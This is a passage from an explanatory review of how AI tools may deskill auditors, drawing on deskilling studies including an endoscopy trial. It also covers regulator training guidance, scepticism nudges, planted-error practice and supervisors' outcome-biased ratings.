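Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2023), in *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance*, try to explain how, why and when these effects occur. Their theory considers how the decision-maker, the situation and the design of the system interact. Design includes how much the system restricts users and how clearly they can see what it is doing. The theory predicts that heavy use of opaque systems leaves people with poorly organised knowledge and erodes the expertise they already had. The paper is theoretical and reports no new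 measurements.

Evidence from older audit software is mostly consistent with the theory. Seethamraju and Hecimovic report that two tests of the original model, from 2005 and 2014, supported most of its propositions. They also cite a 2011 study by Seow in which novices who had to explore on their own found more weaknesses in a company's controls than novices who relied on a system. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2018) cite research from 2008 suggesting that restrictive audit support systems, which tell auditors what to do step by step, hampered early-career auditors' learning.

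Auditors may not notice that they are learning less. In a 2014 study by Dowling and Leech, novices who used a restrictive system felt they were better auditors because the technology made their tasks easier. Seethamraju and Hecimovic describe this as an illusion of competence. An auditor under this illusion won't ask for help, and her manager may not offer any, because her finished workpapers look fine.

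It is less clear how well the theory fits language models. A junior using a checklist system in 2008 followed its steps and could not ask it questions. A junior today can ask a chatbot why a right of return affects revenue, ask follow-up questions, and perhaps learn more than a busy senior would have taught her. Arnold and colleagues (2023) found that decision aids cause less deskilling if they offer explanations automatically and in a form that suits the user's knowledge. But the explanations also have to be right, and a junior will find that hard to judge.

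### What auditors say about losing skills

Audit firms do not seem very worried about loss of skill. Seethamraju and Hecimovic interviewed 14 people: seven audit partners, four auditors and managers, two technology specialists and one leader of a professional body. The interviewees said that their firms use AI for narrow tasks, usually let auditors choose whether to use it, and train junior staff in the technology. At one Big Four firm, more than 10,000 people in 14 countries use a platform for this purpose. In a test of operating expenses, for instance, the firm wants AI to go through the documents first and an auditor to review the results.

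One partner held two views that are hard to reconcile. The first was that the skills juniors need for repetitive tasks "can become obsolete in future and won't impact", because juniors are learning so many technical skills instead. The second was that firms face a dilemma. If they give AI only small, manual jobs, the tool never learns enough to be useful, but if they give it work that requires a lot of judgement, auditors lose their own judgement.

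Only one of the 14 interviewees was an auditor without a more senior title, so nearly all the reassurance about juniors came from people who had learned the work before AI. Seethamraju and Hecimovic accept that their findings may appear optimistic. They saw no explicit loss of competence, but thought a loss might become evident once the tools mature.

Juniors seem more uneasy. *Navigating Professional Skepticism in the Age of AI*, a student study from the University of Gothenburg, drew on interviews and written answers from seven junior auditors in Sweden. They mentioned automation bias, opaque outputs and a worry that AI was gradually displacing independent thinking. They felt confident challenging AI output where their firm actively encouraged questions, but where guidance ended after the first weeks in the job, that confidence depended on the individual.

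Seven people are too few to represent a profession, and people who feel confident about challenging a tool may not do so in practice. Still, this account is consistent with the team simulation Quadackers described, where juniors held back when they did not feel safe to speak.

### Measured skill loss among experienced doctors

Medical researchers have measured loss of skill more directly. In a study published in August 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied Polish endoscopists (doctors who inspect the bowel with a camera) at four medical centres that had introduced an AI system to help them find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. To see whether the doctors' own ability had changed, they compared only colonoscopies performed without the AI, before and after its introduction.

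HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills* reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before they were exposed to AI and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients. The drop of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true decline could be small or quite large. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

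The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as which patients the centres examined without AI. It covered one AI system and 19 doctors, all experienced, according to The Decoder. It cannot show whether the doctors had lost a skill or were just paying less attention when the AI was off. However, numerous trials have found that AI increases detection while doctors are using it, according to Scimex, which published the media release.

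For auditors, the finding matters mainly when a tool is wrong, because that is when a reviewer needs her own skill. In the earlier illustration, a reviewer working alone found 70% of problem contracts. If her ability fell by the same proportion as the endoscopists' detection rate, she would find about 55%. With the good tool, which missed four of 40 problems, an independent reviewer would then miss 1.8 of those four instead of 1.2. With the poor tool, which missed 20, she would miss nine instead of six. A loss of skill therefore adds few missed problems while the tool is good, and the firm may only discover the loss when it uses the tool on a kind of contract the tool handles badly.

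The doctors had learned their job before they started using AI, so the study supports the prediction that experts lose skills they stop using. It does not show whether novices who start with AI fail to learn those skills.

### Whether automation lowers motivation

AI might also affect auditors' judgement within a single day, by making them less interested in the work itself. Holmstrom and Peters cite research showing that auditors attend to more information, think about it more deeply and consider more relevant evidence when that interest is at the front of their minds. They propose experiments to test whether generative AI reduces this motivation and whether judgement suffers as a result.

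Their prediction rests on self-determination theory. A junior who records a tool's answer controls less of the task, learns less from it and has less reason to talk to a colleague. According to the theory, each of these losses reduces her motivation.

The first experiment would compare junior auditors who examine a client's loans themselves with others who leave most of the work to an AI tool. Both groups would spend the same total time on the task and about the same time on each loan. Otherwise, any difference between the groups might arise because the AI group was less tired or had seen more loans.

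In the second experiment, more senior auditors would also judge a different client's loan-loss allowance without AI. Some problems in this second case would be obvious from a single document, while others would require connecting two facts, such as the returns on one type of property and developments in the region where the client lends. The software would record how long each auditor spent on each piece of information.

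Half of the auditors would first rank reasons for finding work rewarding in itself, and the other half would rank something unrelated. If lost motivation is what harms judgement, ranking these reasons should help more among auditors who had used AI than among those who had not. The comparison matters because the group without AI would also have had more practice at judging loans, which could improve their work on the second case regardless of motivation.

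Holmstrom and Peters do not appear to have published results yet. They plan to recruit 120 auditors for each experiment, which gives 30 in each of the second experiment's four groups. Comparing two groups of that size has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. Even if the prompt completely removed a harm of that size, a standard test would miss the prompt's effect about half the time. A null result would therefore not prove that automation is harmless. The experiments also concern a slump lasting minutes or hours, so even a positive result would not measure the effect of years of missed learning.

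### What regulators and standard-setters want firms to teach

Training is the usual answer to all of these problems. The FRC suggests that firms teach staff when to use a tool, how to use it and how to review its output. It expects much of the training content to come from certification, because certification tests show where a tool does and doesn't work. For example, if a firm has tested a contract tool only on short English-language contracts, its training should tell auditors not to use the tool on a 200-page German contract.

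The FRC's advice on using a tool is mostly about prompts. Auditors should define the task precisely, give the tool a reasonable amount to do at once, and tell it to flag any uncertain parts of its output. To review the output, they should learn the tool's purpose, its known faults, the risk of automation bias and ways to avoid it. The FRC's example of a known fault is a tool that sounds confident even when it is wrong. The FRC also wants firms to explain what an output covers and what auditors should do with it under the audit methodology, and to continue training after a tool's launch.

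In its 2021 support material, the IAASB also says training should make clear that auditing standards apply in the same way whether or not the auditor uses a tool, and should stress scepticism and alertness to automation bias. The board also suggests awareness campaigns in which auditors commit themselves to improving audit quality. The research it cites for this idea comes from a medical journal and concerns patients who miss appointments. A commitment to attend an appointment is much easier to keep and to check than a commitment to be more sceptical of software.

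The IAASB's more promising suggestion is a warning tied to a particular piece of work. In its example, senior members of a team warn that the team may trust the client's new costing system for raw materials too readily, because the client has said that it was designed for the purpose and thoroughly tested. The auditor in the timber case would probably have benefited more from such a warning on the day she opened the system than from a general course on cognitive bias eight months earlier.

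### What evidence shows that training changes behaviour

People don't necessarily catch errors just because they know about them, as the Accenture trial of highlighting showed. Tests of training should therefore measure what auditors do afterwards rather than whether they can define automation bias.

Some international audit firms have staff complete Hurtt's questionnaire on scepticism, tell them their scores and urge those with low scores to be more sceptical. Saiewitz, Dodgson and Doxey tested this practice in *Examining the Impact of Audit Firms' Use of Trait Skepticism Feedback*. Participants completed the questionnaire and a week later examined two simulated cases in which a customer's reply did not match the amount the client said the customer owed. The researchers varied whether participants received their score, a prompt to be more sceptical, both or neither.

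The full practice, which combined a questionnaire score with a prompt, led to more sceptical action and more accurate judgement than doing nothing. Only the prompt made participants more accurate, and it did so without adding work, whereas receiving a score made them do more work. The scores also failed to predict how sceptically participants behaved, so the feedback may have been inaccurate.

This is encouraging for training because a short prompt is easy to add. It also supports Nolder and Kadous's warning about measuring scepticism by the amount of extra testing. A firm that judged its course by the increase in auditors' queries would have kept the score feedback and might have dropped the prompt.

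*Enhancing auditors' professional skepticism through nudges* tested two other kinds of message. A nudge influences people's choices through a small change in presentation, without removing any option. The social-norm nudge told auditors that people of their age do well on audits because they pay great attention to detail and notice aggressive financial reporting. The justification nudge told them that regulators had recently sanctioned auditors for failing to identify such reporting, and asked them to imagine answering personally for their opinion.

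The researchers recruited 100 auditors in France, with an average age of 23 and at most a year's experience. Each read 14 pieces of evidence about an invented client, three of which pointed to aggressive accounting, and rated the client's reporting from 1 (not aggressive) to 10 (very aggressive).

| Message | Average rating |
|---|---|
| None | 6.43 |
| Social norm | 6.50 |
| Justification | 6.20 |
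| Both | 7.19 |

Only auditors who received both messages gave a clearly higher rating than those who received neither. Even that result is fragile, because differences this large among the four groups would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The case had no correct rating, so it is also hard to say whether 7.19 is a better answer than 6.43.

A second experiment had a firmer measure but only 20 participants, all young auditors in Canada. They found an average of 1.4 of the three aggressive items after reading the nudges, compared with 0.93 without them. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at the evidence sooner and returned to it more often. But every participant did the task without a nudge first, so part of the improvement could have come from practice. The score also didn't penalise false alarms, so an auditor who called all 14 items aggressive would have scored three out of three.

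Neither set of experiments included an AI tool. They suggest that a specific message delivered close to the task can make auditors look harder at the evidence in front of them. They give less reason to expect that such a message would help when a tool has left something out. A prompt for scepticism could also lead auditors to reject good AI evidence, as in *Man Versus Machine*. The self-affirmation exercise that Gies Business describes addresses that second error, so a firm that used only one of these methods might correct one error and worsen the other.

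### Practice with planted errors and without the tool

The Decoder reports that experts who commented on the endoscopy study called for performance monitoring and regular practice without AI. An audit firm could do something similar. A junior auditor might read the first 20 of a client's contracts herself and record the terms before the tool processes all of them. If each contract takes half an hour, this adds only ten hours to the audit. She learns what ordinary contracts look like, and her manager can compare the terms she recorded with the tool's as a small check on both.

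Planting errors in training sets would give an auditor who reviews an accurate tool more practice at catching mistakes. Suppose 2% of the tool's outputs are wrong. If the firm alters another 3% in a training set, she will meet an error about once in 20 outputs instead of once in 50, and will learn straight away which ones she missed. The set should include plausible omissions as well as wrong figures.

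The exercise also has to reward the auditor for accepting correct outputs. Otherwise the easiest way to catch every planted error is to reject everything. The two scores described earlier, RAIR and RSR, would show whether she had become better at telling good outputs from bad ones or had only become more suspicious. The firm also has to keep altered outputs out of real audit files, where a forgotten one would become an unsupported finding that the firm itself had introduced.

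A firm could test whether such practice works by training some auditors and not others, then testing both groups some months later on errors they had not seen before. If untrained auditors catch half of the errors and the firm hopes training will raise this to 70%, it needs about 90 test errors in each group to have a good chance of detecting the improvement. A large firm could easily run a test of this size, but a small one would need to work with other firms or with its software supplier.

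### When careful work lowers an auditor's rating

Auditors may learn what training teaches but not apply it on the job if they expect to be penalised for doing so. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, studied how supervisors judge a junior who follows up a warning sign. The outcome effect is people's tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person knew at the time.

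The 89 participants were audit seniors from two large international firms, all of whom had evaluated junior staff before. They read about Sam, who was testing the revenue of a sporting-goods division. Its sales had risen by 7% while its workforce and production space had each shrunk by about a fifth. Sam investigated, doubled the number of items tested and went well over the time budget. In every version, the cause was that the division had moved some work overseas. Half of the seniors read that Sam's extra work also revealed that the overseas operation was recording revenue too early, while the rest read that it revealed no misstatement.

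The seniors then rated Sam's overall performance from −5 (below expectations) to +5 (above expectations). For some of them, the budget file included the reason Sam had done the extra work.

| What the extra work found | Rating without an explanation | Rating with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No misstatement | 1.63 | 1.67 |
| A misstatement | 3.17 | 3.35 |

Sam had the same evidence and made the same decision in both cases, but the seniors' average rating was about half as high when the accounts turned out to be right. Brazel and colleagues call this a penalty, but a rating of 1.65 is still above "met expectations", so it would be more exact to say that the seniors gave Sam much less credit.

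The explanation made almost no difference to the ratings. It may have led seniors to see the extra hours as a normal cost of the audit when Sam had found nothing, but the evidence for this is weak. It did not change what they thought of Sam's performance. The original 2016 study tested two other remedies, and neither removed the effect. In one, the junior consulted the supervisor during the investigation. In the other, the team had stronger support from the client's audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit.

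A rough calculation shows how this could discourage an auditor. Suppose she would get a rating of 2 if she ignored a warning sign and finished on time. (The experiment did not measure this, so the figure is invented.) If the chance of a misstatement is *p*, following up gives her an average rating of

3.26*p* + 1.65(1 − *p*)

which exceeds 2 only when *p* is greater than about 22%. An auditor who cared only about her rating would let a one-in-ten chance of a misstatement pass, although for the audit itself a one-in-ten chance may be well worth investigating.

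Checking AI output is even less likely to uncover a problem. If a tool is wrong 2% of the time, 98 out of 100 checks will find nothing, and the auditor's average rating for checking would be 1.68 on the same scale. As the tool improves, she will be thanked less often for checking it. Supervisors may judge routine checks differently from Sam's investigation, but both take time and usually find nothing.

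The study tested seniors, so managers and partners may judge differently. Brazel and colleagues also left open whether juniors begin to ignore inconsistencies after supervisors mark them down several times. If they do, their appraisals would work against what a training course teaches.

### Time budgets and possible remedies

Time budgets put the same pressure on auditors before anyone rates them. In the earlier illustration, a year's board minutes took three hours to read and the AI summary another 20 minutes. If a firm assumes that the summary replaces most of the reading and budgets one hour, the auditor must either overrun by two hours and 20 minutes or skip, without anyone noticing, the reading that her firm's approval of the tool depended on. Li and colleagues told all of their participants that the budget was nearly exhausted, so their experiment cannot show how many more would have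 followed up the warning if they had had more time.

Auditors may do less work even if they have lost no skill and have no bias. Schoendube and Schoendube-Pirchegger (2025), in *Availability of AI tools and their effect on the auditing process*, analyse a mathematical model in which an auditor who has an AI tool chooses to put in less effort. This cancels out the tool's contribution, so the chance of detecting actual fraud stays the same. They also find that the settings that make the audit cheapest are not always those that make fraud least likely, so an auditor who can adjust the tool may not choose the safest ones. These results follow from the model's assumptions and are not evidence of how firms behave. But training could not solve the problem in the model, because the auditor already understands the tool.

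When planning an audit, firms could set aside hours for checking AI output and not let teams use them for other work. An auditor who checks and finds nothing would then still be within budget. This would give up some of the savings that justified buying the tool. It also wouldn't ensure careful checking, since an auditor could spend the hours clicking through citations.

Changing how supervisors rate staff is harder, given that three attempted remedies have failed. Brazel and colleagues suggest recording several cases of justified scepticism that found nothing, so that supervisors see how common such cases are, or making supervisors more accountable for their ratings. A more direct method would be to have the supervisor rate a junior's decision to investigate before either of them knows the result, so that the result can't influence the rating. Firms could also count performance on planted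 errors towards appraisals. Because the right answer is known in advance, a supervisor could give an auditor credit for checking an output carefully and correctly accepting it.
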